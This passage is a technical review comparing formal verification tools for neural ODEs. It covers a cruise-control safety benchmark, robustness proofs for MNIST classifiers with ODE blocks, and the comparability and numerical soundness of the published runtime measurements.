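The controller outputs only a command, but the next ODE block also needs the current state of both cars. The discrete layers therefore have to pass the state on unchanged. A ReLU layer can do this with two extra neurons per value, because z = ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z).

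As on the cartpole, if a tool does not keep each command paired with its state, its analysis must also include combinations that never occur, such as the smallest gap with the weakest braking. Here, the pairing between command and state can be lost 50 times.

### The safe distance

The lead car receives a command of -2 m/s² at the start. For the next 5 seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

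$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \ge 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. This is much stricter than avoiding a collision. At 30 m/s, the required gap is 52 metres.

The lead car's initial position is between 90 and 110 metres and the ego car's is between 10 and 11, so the smallest initial gap is 79 metres. In the original benchmark, the lead car's initial speed is between 32 and 32.2 m/s and the ego car's is between 30 and 30.2.

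These numbers leave a lot of room. If we ignore drag, braking puts the lead car 20.5 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed after 5 seconds. In the worst case, with the ego car holding 30.2 m/s and never braking, the final gap is

$$79 + 5 \times (32 - 30.2) - 20.5 = 67.5 \text{ metres},$$

and the condition requires only 52.3. The controller could therefore ignore the lead car for the whole 5 seconds, as long as it didn't speed up much. That makes the benchmark a mild test of the controller, although a tool still has to rule out a bad command for every state in the set.

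### Three proofs in 2022

NNVODE proved the property for all three models with the same controller:

| Model of the cars | Time (s) | Size of the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 | Smallest |
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 | Largest |
| Tanh neural ODE | 998.7 | In between |

Each proof covers a model of the cars, so a real car that responds differently could still get too close.

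Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the range of the actual distance with the range of the required distance over time and found no overlap. This check is sound but stricter than necessary, because the smallest actual distance and the largest required distance may belong to different trajectories.

The three models have different true reachable sets, so the sizes of the computed sets do not measure tightness. NNVODE's linear method adds no error, so the linear model's larger set probably reflects what the network learned.

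The tanh model took 20 seconds per control step, about 1,160 times as long as the linear model, which took 0.017 seconds. The linear run's time includes the controller, so nearly all of the tanh run's time must have gone into the ODE block and the conversions around it.

The linear model needs only one matrix exponential because every control step covers the same 0.1 seconds. For the tanh model, NNVODE has to convert the set and run CORA's step-by-step linearisation 50 times.

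Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the slow run, because the original equations are nonlinear too and took only 14.9 seconds. Their one nonlinear term is drag, whose second derivative is always -0.0002. If a speed varies by 0.1 m/s around the middle of the set, the part that linearisation neglects is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0002 \times 0.1^2 = 0.000001.$$

The second derivatives of a tanh network, by contrast, are long formulas whose values change with the state, so CORA has to bound them again as the reachable set moves.

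The extra computation adds little accuracy in this application. As speed falls from 32 to 23 m/s, roughly the lead car's range as it brakes, the drag term falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A linear network could replace this term with a constant, and the error in the car's position would be less than 0.2 metres after 5 seconds. The tanh network cannot model drag any better, because neither network receives the speeds as inputs.

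The gaps between the linear method's time points hardly matter here. If the points were 0.1 seconds apart, the distance between the cars could change by less than a metre from one point to the next, far less than the available margin.

### Wider speed ranges in 2026

With the original initial ranges, TNODEV proved the property in a single reachability call. To test the splitting loop, Sayed and colleagues widened both speed ranges from 0.2 m/s wide to 2 m/s wide, so the lead car starts between 31 and 33 m/s and the ego car between 29 and 31 m/s.

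This makes the problem much harder. If both cars start at 31 m/s and the ego car keeps its speed, the gap after 5 seconds is 58.5 metres and the required gap is 53.4 metres. The margin for a car that doesn't brake has fallen from 15 metres to 5.

TNODEV used the same three splitting rules as on the other benchmarks:

| Model | Rule | Iterations | Verified cells | Verdict | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
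| Linear | Naive | 15 | 8 | SAFE | 4.78 |
| Linear | MSIR | 7 | 4 | SAFE | 2.72 |
| Linear | ING | 1,087 | 0 | UNKNOWN | 120 |
| Tanh | Naive | 41 | 21 | SAFE | 20.03 |
| Tanh | MSIR | 37 | 19 | SAFE | 29.61 |
| Tanh | ING | 607 | 0 | UNKNOWN | 120 |

These times can't be compared directly with those from 2022. TNODEV started from speed ranges ten times as wide and had to bound between 7 and 41 cells to finish a proof, while NNVODE computed one reachable set. TNODEV also ran on a newer computer with 16 cores, and the two groups may not have used the same tanh network. TNODEV's time for the single call on the original ranges would be the closest comparison, but Sayed and colleagues don't report it.

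Comparing the two models within each tool is safer. NNVODE took over a thousand times as long on the tanh model as on the linear one, while TNODEV took 4 times as long with the naive rule and 11 times as long with MSIR. Sayed and colleagues attribute TNODEV's slowdown to the higher cost of each step with tanh, but the larger number of cells contributed more. With the naive rule, the tanh model needed 2.7 times as many iterations, and each one took 1.5 times as long. With MSIR, the factors were 5.3 and 2.1.

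The naive rule splits the lead car's position first because its range is 20 metres wide. MSIR weights each width by the coordinate's influence. Positions don't appear on the right-hand side of the cars' equations, so if MSIR's scores come from those equations alone, it splits the speeds first. Halving both speed ranges gives four cells, the same number MSIR needed on the linear model.

On the tanh model, MSIR needed four fewer iterations than the naive rule but took almost ten minutes longer. Sayed and colleagues do not explain why. TNODEV processes cells in parallel, so most cores are idle when only a few cells are waiting, and this may have happened more often with MSIR.

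ING ran for two hours on each model without verifying any cells. Sayed and colleagues again blame its extra bounding calls, but those don't explain why ING verified nothing in 1,087 iterations when MSIR finished in 7.

A flaw in the ING rule could explain this. ING chooses a side without regard to its width, and in the original benchmark both accelerations start at exactly zero, so their sides have zero width. Cutting such a side produces two copies of the same cell. If ING kept choosing these sides, it would have bounded the same set repeatedly, and more time would not have helped. The other two rules avoid this because they always give a side of zero width a score of zero.

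### The original problem in the 2026 competition

The version with the original equations is a regular benchmark in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural network control systems complements VNN-COMP, which tests networks outside a control loop. In 2026 the category had 12 benchmarks and four participating tools, all of which proved the cruise-control property:

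| Tool | Method | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 3.176 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds for the controller, Taylor models for the cars | 2.920 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the controller, Taylor models for the cars | 0.492 |
| immrax | Intervals | 0.120 |

All four tools ran on the same server, but Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition does not aim to rank them. Immrax also solved a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. This assumption can change the result, as it did on a pendulum benchmark where immrax found a violation but the other three tools proved that the sampled version meets its specification.

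CROWN-Reach uses Flow\* to enclose the motion of the cars. Flow\* timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE in the 2022 comparison, but here it contributed to a proof that took less than 3 seconds. The two results are consistent because the cars' equations are far simpler than a tanh network. JuliaReach's time is shorter than the 0.86 seconds NNVODE needed for the learned linear model in 2022, although the hardware was different. For this property, replacing the original equations with a linear neural ODE now saves little time.

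In all 12 benchmarks, the networks are controllers, and the plants (the systems under control) are known equations of motion rather than neural ODEs. One of the 12 is the competition's cartpole, which has four states and a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, unlike the 12-state version with a recurrent controller. Its 10-second horizon takes 500 control steps, ten times as many as cruise control. Only CORA proved the cartpole property, and only after the initial ranges were shrunk to 40 per cent. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too loose.

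GoTube and NNV took part in the 2024 edition, as Manzanas Lopez and others reported that year. NNV returned in 2025, but neither NNV nor TNODEV took part in 2026.

A learned plant would fit the competition's format, since the organisers share plants as plain equations, for example in MATLAB functions. CROWN-Reach already searches for counterexamples, computes reachable sets and splits the input. Sayed and colleagues present this combination as new for neural ODEs. On a quadrotor benchmark, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 cells and proved the property in 58 minutes. The tanh cruise-control model would be a natural first test of whether it can also prove properties when both the controller and the plant are neural networks.

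## MNIST digit classifiers with an ODE block

The NNVODE and TNODEV papers also test image classifiers whose ODE blocks have hundreds or thousands of states. These blocks are all linear, and the largest nonlinear system in these papers is the cartpole, with 12 states. The classifiers classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The verifier has to prove that no small change to an image changes the digit the network predicts.

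Proofs matter here because a failed attack on a neural ODE may show only that the attack was weak. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite two studies in which neural ODE classifiers withstood altered images better than conventional networks. But *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study in which stronger attacks removed much of that advantage. Many attacks use the gradient to find the pixel changes that do the most damage, and a solver that adapts its step size to the input may obscure that gradient.

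### Six networks

Three of the classifiers are fully connected (FNODE) and three are convolutional (CNODE). Each has one linear ODE block:

| Network | Layers before the ODE block | ReLU neurons | States in the block | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 64 and 10 ReLU neurons | 74 | 10 | 96.95% |
| FNODE-M | 64 and 32 ReLU neurons, 16 linear | 96 | 16 | 97.72% |
| FNODE-L | 64, 32, 32 and 32 ReLU neurons, 16 linear | 160 | 16 | 97.57% |
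| CNODE-S | Two convolutions with 4 channels | 3,380 | 676 | 97.06% |
| CNODE-M | Two convolutions with 10 channels | 8,450 | 1,690 | 98.11% |
| CNODE-L | Two convolutions with 16 channels | 13,520 | 2,704 | 96.02% |

The first convolution slides 3 × 3 filters over the image and produces a 26 × 26 map for each channel. The second moves its filters two positions at a time, which reduces each map to 13 × 13. In CNODE-S, the 4 channels give 4 × 13 × 13 = 676 numbers, which are the initial state of the ODE block. Each convolution has a batch normalisation (a rescaling that is affine after training) and a ReLU.

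After the block, a fully connected layer computes ten scores, one for each digit. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a verifier can compare the scores directly.

### What counts as robust

Let x be an image whose pixels have values $x_p$ from 0 to 255. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the set of altered images is

$$X_\varepsilon = \{\, x' : |x'_p - x_p| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } p \,\},$$

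which is a box in 784 dimensions. The network is robust at x if it gives every image in this set the same label as x. In terms of the scores, if the network reads x as the digit t, then $y_t$ must stay above the other nine scores throughout the set.

The second kind of attack changes only 80 pixels, about a tenth of the image, but by larger amounts. The box has zero width in the other 704 dimensions, so a proof covers only changes to the 80 chosen pixels. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't say how they chose them.

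An image counts as robust here if the network gives every altered version the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. CNODE-L misclassifies about 2 images in 50, and those images can still count as robust.

### Proofs on 50 images in 2022

For each attack, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues drew 50 random images and computed one reachable set per image. The number of images with a proof was:

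| Network | All pixels, 0.5 | All pixels, 1 | All pixels, 2 | 80 pixels, 2.55 | 80 pixels, 12.75 | 80 pixels, 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 50 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| FNODE-M | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| FNODE-L | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| CNODE-S | 49 | 48 | 43 | 49 | 47 | 39 |
| CNODE-M | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CNODE-L | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

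The average times per image, in seconds, were:

| Network | All pixels, 0.5 | All pixels, 1 | All pixels, 2 | 80 pixels, 2.55 | 80 pixels, 12.75 | 80 pixels, 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE-S | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| FNODE-M | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.211 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| FNODE-L | 0.108 | 0.167 | 0.505 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.071 |
| CNODE-S | 13.95 | 15.82 | 17.58 | 1.94 | 3.12 | 4.46 |
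| CNODE-M | 176.5 | 193.8 | 293.8 | 21.45 | 83.28 | 182.0 |
| CNODE-L | 1,064 | 1,089 | 1,736 | 234.6 | 522.7 | 779.3 |

The paper gives the smallest change to all pixels as 0.05 in the text but 0.5 in the table, and the table is probably right. In the NNV 2.0 paper, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues repeated the test on CNODE-S and CNODE-M with changes of up to 0.5, using 5 random images. They proved robustness for every image, in an average of 16.3 seconds on CNODE-S and 119.9 seconds on CNODE-M, close to the 2022 times.

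An image without a proof may still be robust, so the counts are lower limits on the number of robust images. They also come from a small sample. Even if all 50 random images were proved robust, the proof rate on MNIST as a whole could be as low as 94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The convolutional networks take far longer, and their computation times grow faster than their size. CNODE-M has 2.5 times as many ReLU neurons as CNODE-S but took 13 times as long at 0.5. CNODE-L has 1.6 times as many as CNODE-M and took 6 times as long. At 2, CNODE-L needed about 24 hours of computation for its 50 images.

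Larger changes take longer to verify because they leave more ReLU neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron makes the star more complex. Attacks on 80 pixels start from a star with 80 coefficients instead of 784, which probably explains why most of them took much less time.

### TNODEV's pipeline for classifiers

In 2026, Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 on CNODE-S and CNODE-M. TNODEV has no methods of its own for discrete layers, so they built a pipeline in which NNV does most of the work:

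1. NNV propagates a star set through the convolutions and ReLUs.
2. The pipeline encloses that star in a box.
3. TNODEV computes a new box for the output of the linear ODE block.
4. The pipeline rewrites the new box as a star, and NNV propagates it through the output layer.

The pipeline has two modes for the second step. LP-tight mode solves linear programs to find the exact range of each coordinate under the star's inequalities. Fast mode ignores the inequalities and lets each coefficient vary freely between its own limits, which is still sound but can give wider ranges.

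TNODEV's usual method for ODE blocks, mixed monotonicity, certified no image on either network within the iteration and time limits when all pixels could change. It succeeded only when a single pixel could change, taking about 26 minutes per image. Sayed and colleagues attribute the method's poor performance to the wrapping effect, so for this benchmark they used the matrix exponential, which needs only one box, at the final time.

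They tested the first 50 images in MNIST's test set, with changes of up to 0.5/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This corresponds to the 0.5 in the 2022 table:

| Network | Method | Images certified | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE-S | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| CNODE-S | TNODEV, LP-tight | 29 | 22.97 |
| CNODE-S | TNODEV, fast | 29 | 2.20 |
| CNODE-M | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| CNODE-M | TNODEV, LP-tight | 30 | 35.87 |
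| CNODE-M | TNODEV, fast | 30 | 0.83 |

Sayed and colleagues summarise this as a speedup of 5 to 200 times, but that range applies only to fast mode. In LP-tight mode, TNODEV took twice as long as NNV 2.0 on CNODE-S.

The factor of 200 also has causes other than the use of stars instead of boxes. For CNODE-M, TNODEV's own step takes about 11 million multiplications per image, which a modern processor does in milliseconds. If the reported times cover the whole pipeline, most of the 0.83 seconds must go to NNV's layers and other overhead. In that case, the convolutional part takes NNV less than a second, and NNV 2.0 presumably spends nearly all of its 166 seconds on the ODE block, the output layer and the final check. TNODEV computes the matrix exponential once per network and reuses it for every image. If NNV 2.0 recomputes it for each image, storing the result would remove part of its disadvantage.

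### The tightest box after a linear block

A linear ODE block turns its input x into Mx + c, where M is the matrix exponential over the integration time. Suppose x lies in a box with centre m and half-widths $r_j$. The i-th output is

$$y_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j + c_i.$$

In a box, each $x_j$ can vary without affecting the others. To make $y_i$ as large as possible, set $x_j$ to its upper limit wherever $M_{ij}$ is positive and to its lower limit wherever $M_{ij}$ is negative. Each term then exceeds its value at the centre by $|M_{ij}|\, r_j$. The opposite choices give the minimum, so the exact range of $y_i$ is

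$$(Mm + c)_i \pm \sum_j |M_{ij}|\, r_j.$$

Each limit is reached at a corner of the input box, so no narrower interval would be sound. Computing this interval for every i gives the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the block's true outputs.

If all the half-widths equal δ, the half-width of $y_i$ is δ times the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. The largest row sum is about 10.5 for CNODE-S and 14.1 for CNODE-M, so a single coordinate can become that many times wider. Real input boxes have unequal sides, and on representative images the combined width of all coordinates grew by a factor of 6.91 for CNODE-S and 8.36 for CNODE-M.

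Wide ranges alone don't make the box a bad enclosure, because each coordinate really can reach both of its limits. The trouble is that different coordinates reach them from different input corners. A block with two states shows the consequence:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \frac{dx_2}{dt} = (\ln 3)(x_1 + x_2), \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{bmatrix},$$

where M is for an integration time of 1 and both row sums are 9. Let $x_1$ range over [0.4, 0.6] and $x_2$ over [-0.1, 0.1], and treat the two outputs as the scores of two digits. The tightest box allows $y_1$ to be anywhere in [1.6, 3.4] and $y_2$ anywhere in [1.1, 2.9]. These ranges overlap, so $y_1 - y_2$ could apparently be as low as -1.3, and the verifier can't prove that the first digit wins. But

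$$y_1 - y_2 = (5x_1 + 4x_2) - (4x_1 + 5x_2) = x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.3.$$

The block adds the same large amount to both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it. A star set represents both scores in terms of the same coefficients, so it gives the exact minimum difference, 0.3.

### Ten shared sums

The convolutional classifiers have the same structure on a larger scale. According to the 2022 architecture table, the network inside each of their ODE blocks has a hidden layer of only ten neurons. Its matrix is therefore $A = W_2 W_1$, where $W_1$ has ten rows and $W_2$ has ten columns. Substituting this into the series for the matrix exponential gives

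$$M = I + W_2 K W_1, \qquad K = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{t_f^k}{k!}\,(W_1 W_2)^{k-1}.$$

K is only a 10 × 10 matrix. Each of the 676 outputs of CNODE-S's block equals the corresponding input plus a constant and a weighted combination of the same ten sums, $W_1 x$. The identity matrix contributes at most 1 to any row sum, so these shared sums contribute at least 9.5 of the 10.5.

All 676 outputs depend on the same ten sums. The star represents this shared dependence but the box does not, so with the box, the analysis of the output layer must include combinations in which one coordinate uses the highest value of a sum while its neighbour uses the lowest.

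### Where the 20 missing proofs went

TNODEV certified 20 fewer images than NNV 2.0 on each network. Sayed and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the ODE block. They argue that the information lost when the star becomes a box can't explain it, because LP-tight and fast mode certified the same number of images.

That argument covers only part of the loss. LP-tight mode computes tighter ranges for the individual coordinates, but both modes discard the relations between coordinates before the ODE block begins. The equal counts show that tighter ranges at that point don't help, but the lost relations may still matter.

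A simple change to the pipeline would separate the two losses. Let w be the output layer's weights for the correct digit minus its weights for a rival digit. The difference between the two scores is then $w^\top(Mx + c)$ plus a constant. The verifier can multiply w by M first and bound the result directly over the box that enters the block. Its half-width would be the left side of

$$\sum_j \Big| \sum_i w_i M_{ij} \Big|\, r_j \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i| \sum_j |M_{ij}|\, r_j,$$

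whereas boxing the block's output gives the right side at best. In the two-state example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 1.8, and only the left side is small enough for a proof.

This calculation uses only boxes, and the program would need to multiply the weights by M just once per network. It removes all the loss from boxing the block's output. If TNODEV still fell short of NNV 2.0, the remaining gap would come from the conversion before the block. Sayed and colleagues do not report testing this.

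### Doubling the perturbation

When Sayed and colleagues doubled the allowed change, ε, to 1/255, TNODEV certified only 1 of 50 images on each network, in both modes. Most widths in the calculation grow roughly in proportion to ε, so doubling ε roughly doubles the computed uncertainty in the scores. So in nearly all of TNODEV's earlier proofs, the correct digit's lead was less than about twice the minimum needed.

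Citing the 2022 paper, Sayed and colleagues report that NNV proved 49 of 50 images robust on CNODE-S and all 50 on CNODE-M at a perturbation of 1/255. But the 2022 table gives a share of 0.96 for CNODE-S at 1/255, which is 48 images. The table's result for 0.5/255 is 49 images, so they may have read the wrong column. The correction makes little difference to the comparison with TNODEV, which proved 1 image robust, though the two results also come from different sets of 50 images. At 2/255, NNVODE still proved 43 images robust on CNODE-S and all 50 on CNODE-M.

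The smaller size, 0.5/255, is also a weak test because its perturbation set contains no stored image except the original. MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a change of at most 0.5 can't turn one whole number into another. A proof at this size covers only fractional changes, such as small errors from rescaling the image. At 1/255 every pixel can take at least two whole values, so the set contains at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, stored images. This is the smallest perturbation size at which the set includes any other stored image, and TNODEV's pipeline almost always fails there.

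TNODEV tightens loose boxes by splitting the input, but this is unlikely to help much against changes to the whole image, because cutting every pixel's range once would produce $2^{784}$ cells. Sayed and colleagues ran this comparison without splitting and leave splitting for future work. It would be more realistic to try it on attacks that change only a handful of pixels.

### What linear blocks leave untested

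The six classifiers do test whether a tool can pass large sets between discrete layers and an ODE block. They say little about enclosing the solutions of a differential equation, because a linear block has an exact formula. The output layer, with weights $W_3$ and biases $b_3$, is affine too, so the two combine into one layer:

$$y = W_3(Mx + c) + b_3 = (W_3 M)\,x + (W_3 c + b_3).$$

With a fixed integration time, CNODE-S therefore computes the same scores as a conventional network with two convolutions and one fully connected layer. Substituting that network makes it possible to use an ordinary verifier for convolutional networks, with no support for differential equations. The formula with K also makes M quick to compute, since even the 2,704-dimensional block of CNODE-L requires only a calculation with a 10 × 10 matrix.

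The comparison is also a poor test of TNODEV's main features, because it uses neither mixed monotonicity nor splitting, and NNV handles all the discrete layers. It mainly shows how many proofs fail when a box replaces a star around one large affine map.

With a tanh in the block, the substitution would no longer work, and the tools would have to enclose nonlinear dynamics. That would be a large step for the convolutional networks, because their 676 states give 676³, or about 309 million, second derivatives to bound at every time step, compared with 1,728 for the cartpole. A nonlinear version of FNODE-S, with only ten states, would be a more feasible start. GAINS (2022), a solver-based method by Zeqiri and colleagues, is meant for classifiers with nonlinear ODE blocks.

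## How comparable the published measurements are

Most published runtimes and set sizes for neural ODEs come from two papers, and in both, the developers of one tool also ran its competitors. They chose time steps, polynomial orders and other settings that can change a runtime many times over. In the 2026 paper it is also unclear which steps of a calculation they timed.

### Three to five tries per tool

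Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried three to five parameter combinations per benchmark and used the best results, but they don't define "best". Each combination gives both a runtime and a set size, and the fastest combination often doesn't give the tightest set.

A tool's settings can affect running time as much as the choice of tool. On the two-state oscillator, CORA took 19 times as long with its slowest settings as with its fastest, and the reachable sets were almost the same. The comparison between tools was meant to show differences of about 10 to 20 times.

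The main settings in that comparison probably had these effects:

| Tool | Setting in 2022 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flow\* | Polynomial orders from 6 to 30 on nonlinear systems | Much slower, and probably behind many of the timeouts |
| GoTube | Tolerance μ of 1.5 | Larger sets, but fewer samples and so less time |
| GoTube | 99 per cent confidence, a ball every 0.01 seconds | Slower |
| GoTube | Batches of 1,000 samples, no graphics card in the listed hardware | Probably slower |
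| JuliaReach | Order 1 in the initial state | Faster, but looser for wide input sets |
| JuliaReach | Tolerance of $10^{-10}$ | Shorter steps, so slower but tighter |
| NNVODE | Not listed | Unknown |

The approach has merit because all four tools ran on the same desktop with the same two-hour limit, and anyone who disagrees with the competitors' settings can look them up. A few attempts by a competent outsider are also close to what most engineers would manage. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, lets tool authors set their own parameters, but its organisers, Ladner and colleagues, list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, was built partly to find out what non-experts can achieve with simple methods. It solved 1,551 instances in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

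In a cartpole experiment run by NNVODE's developers, JuliaReach beat NNVODE by a factor of more than 20. This result is fairly reliable, because expert tuning of JuliaReach would probably have widened the gap.

The Flow\* timeouts may be due to poorly chosen settings. Flow\* needs at least a time step, a polynomial order and a trial error interval. Three values for each give 27 combinations, so five attempts can easily miss the good ones. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues cite these timeouts as a sign that general tools for differential equations may fail on most neural ODEs. But JuliaReach, another general tool, finished every benchmark in the same table.

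### Why is NNV faster than CORA?

NNV 2.0 uses CORA for nonlinear ODE blocks. It should therefore take about as long as CORA, plus a little for converting the sets. Yet Sayed and colleagues list it as about six times faster on both systems they timed in 2026. Their slides from December 2025 contain earlier measurements of the same two systems:

| System | Measurement | NNV 2.0 (s) | CORA (s) | Ratio |
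|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh spiral | December 2025 | 17.25 | 19.64 | 1.1 |
| Tanh spiral | June 2026 | 4.20 | 24.99 | 6.0 |
| Attractor | December 2025 | 11.98 | 13.22 | 1.1 |
| Attractor | June 2026 | 2.16 | 12.34 | 5.7 |

In December the two tools took nearly the same time. By June, NNV's runs were four to six times faster, while CORA's had changed much less, so the factor of six can't be a fixed property of the tools.

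A longer time step in the NNV runs would explain the change in runtime, because with fixed steps, runtime is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Looser settings would also be consistent with NNV's larger reachable set on the attractor, though the two tools' volumes were measured differently.

Caching is another possible explanation, since CORA can reuse the formulas it derives for a system's derivatives. If the June timings included this derivation for CORA but not for NNV, it would have added a one-off delay of up to 21 seconds for CORA on the spiral and 10 on the attractor. The spiral's formulas are more complicated, so it is plausible that they would take longer to derive. NNV may also have called a different version of CORA.

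Sayed and colleagues report their hardware and their MATLAB and CORA versions, but their account of the comparison omits the time step, zonotope order and final time. The published text doesn't contain enough information to determine which explanation is right.

### Did the timing include TNODEV's flowpipe?

TNODEV's speed is harder to interpret. It relies on CORA for a rough flowpipe, yet its calls took 0.30 and 0.32 seconds, which is 83 and 39 times faster than CORA's own runs.

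Sayed and colleagues describe the measurement as the time to compute one enclosure from the initial set, which would include the flowpipe. But they omit the flowpipe when they list the computation a call requires.

The verification runs offer a rough check. The naive and MSIR splitting rules needed different numbers of iterations on the same system, so dividing the difference in time by the difference in iterations removes the start-up time:

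| System | States | Listed single call (s) | Time per extra iteration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | Not reported | 0.15 |
| Tanh spiral | 2 | 0.30 | 2.41 |
| Attractor | 5 | 0.32 | 2.41 |
| Cartpole | 12 | Not reported | 0.05 |

These estimates are crude because TNODEV processes cells in parallel and uses more cores when the queue is long. On the tanh spiral and the attractor, an extra iteration took about eight times as long as the listed call. Computing a new CORA flowpipe for every cell could explain this. However, that computation is unlikely to take exactly the same time on two such different systems, so a fixed overhead in MATLAB is also possible.

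The cartpole times suggest the opposite. At 0.05 seconds per iteration, TNODEV used less than a second of processor time for each cell, even if all 16 cores were busy throughout. NNVODE needed 404 seconds to enclose one second of the cartpole's motion, though on an older computer. TNODEV can't have computed anything nearly as detailed for each cell.

It may have computed one flowpipe for the whole initial box and reused it for every cell. This would be sound, since every cell lies inside that box, and the run's estimated 53 seconds of start-up would be long enough to compute it. However, smaller cells would no longer get tighter derivative bounds, and reuse would not explain the 2.41 seconds on the smaller systems.

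The headline result depends considerably on whether the 0.30 seconds included the flowpipe. If it did not, and a complete call takes 2.41 seconds, TNODEV is 1.7 times faster than NNV 2.0 on the spiral and slightly slower on the attractor. Its lead over CORA falls to a factor of about 10 on the spiral and 5 on the attractor. If the 0.30 seconds did include the flowpipe, the factor of 83 mostly reflects the difference between coarse and fine settings, because CORA can also enclose the spiral in less than 0.30 seconds with coarse settings. Resolving this would require timing the flowpipe, the Jacobian bound and the simulation separately.

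### Sound on paper, sound in code

The soundness proofs for these tools assume exact arithmetic. TNODEV's proof also assumes an exact solution of the larger system that gives the lower and upper limits, but the program uses an ordinary numerical solver, so the computed limits can be slightly too narrow.

A deliberately crude solver makes the problem visible. Take $dx/dt = -x$ with x(0) in [1, 2]. After one unit of time, the true upper limit is $2e^{-1} \approx 0.736$. Euler's method with ten steps gives

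$$2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.697.$$

A verifier that trusted this number would "prove" that x ends below 0.7, which is false for starting values near 2.

Modern solvers are far more accurate, but they control an estimate of the error, not a guaranteed bound. MATLAB's standard solvers have a default absolute tolerance of 0.000001 per step. If TNODEV keeps this default, the tolerance is 1 per cent of the cartpole's initial half-width of 0.0001. Most of TNODEV's boxes are loose enough to cover such an error, but this is not guaranteed on a system where the box is nearly exact or where a cell passes by a tiny margin.

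The gap looks repairable. The argument for mixed monotonicity needs only limits that move outward at least as fast as required. Suppose $\tilde l$ and $\tilde u$ are curves fitted to the solver's output, starting at or outside the corners of the input box. If they satisfy

$$\frac{d\tilde l_i}{dt} \le g_i(\tilde l, \tilde u), \qquad \frac{d\tilde u_i}{dt} \ge g_i(\tilde u, \tilde l)$$

for every coordinate i at all times, no trajectory can cross them. A program could widen the curves a little and check these inequalities with interval arithmetic, rounding every bound outward. It would not have to trust the solver at all.

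The other tools handle these errors differently. Flow\* rounds its intervals outward, and JuliaReach checks its Taylor models with interval arithmetic. CORA's zonotope operations use ordinary double-precision arithmetic and don't account for rounding error, which is usually much smaller than the linearisation error that CORA does enclose. NNV inherits this limitation in nonlinear blocks, and the matrix exponential it computes for linear blocks is also rounded. GoTube's confidence level covers the choice of samples but not the numerical error in simulating them.

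Star sets also depend on a linear-programming solver. Sayed and colleagues found that MATLAB's `linprog` occasionally ran into degenerate problems when they extracted coordinate ranges from NNV's stars.

Such details affect results in practice, at least for conventional networks. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, 8 of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate returned 955 such answers, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT returned 94, CORA one, and NNV none.

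The organisers also had to change how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples with small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input that was only nearly valid, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that reports a proof. TNODEV's FALSIFIED verdict has the same problem because it is based on a simulated trajectory that may end very close to the boundary.

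A stricter option is to have a small, trusted program check every proof. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Fabian Immler set a precedent for differential equations by proving his solver correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. None of the neural ODE measurements discussed here come with a proof checked this way.

### No neural ODE in the competitions

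An independent competition would avoid many of these problems, but VNN-COMP has tested neural ODE tools only on other kinds of network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the network types of all 25 scored benchmarks, and none is a neural ODE. NNV took part that year, and its team mentioned neural ODE support in the tool's description.

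The answer for 2026 is slightly less certain because several of the 30 benchmarks have no description yet. Ladner and colleagues describe none of the others as a neural ODE. One of the benchmarks without a description is a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark with a single network and 50 instances. It is unclear from the name whether the network is a controller, a model of the cars or both.

The most closely related benchmark with a description is LSNC-ReLU, in which a small ReLU network approximates the motion of a quadrotor. To show that a neural controller keeps the quadrotor stable, the verifier checks a condition throughout a region of states, which doesn't require enclosing the solution of a differential equation.

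VNN-COMP's file format, ONNX, is one obstacle because it has no standard operator for solving a differential equation. The MNIST classifiers could still be entered with their linear ODE blocks rewritten as fully connected layers. For a tanh block, someone could write out the steps of a fixed-step solver as ordinary layers, but a proof would then cover that solver's output, not the exact solution.

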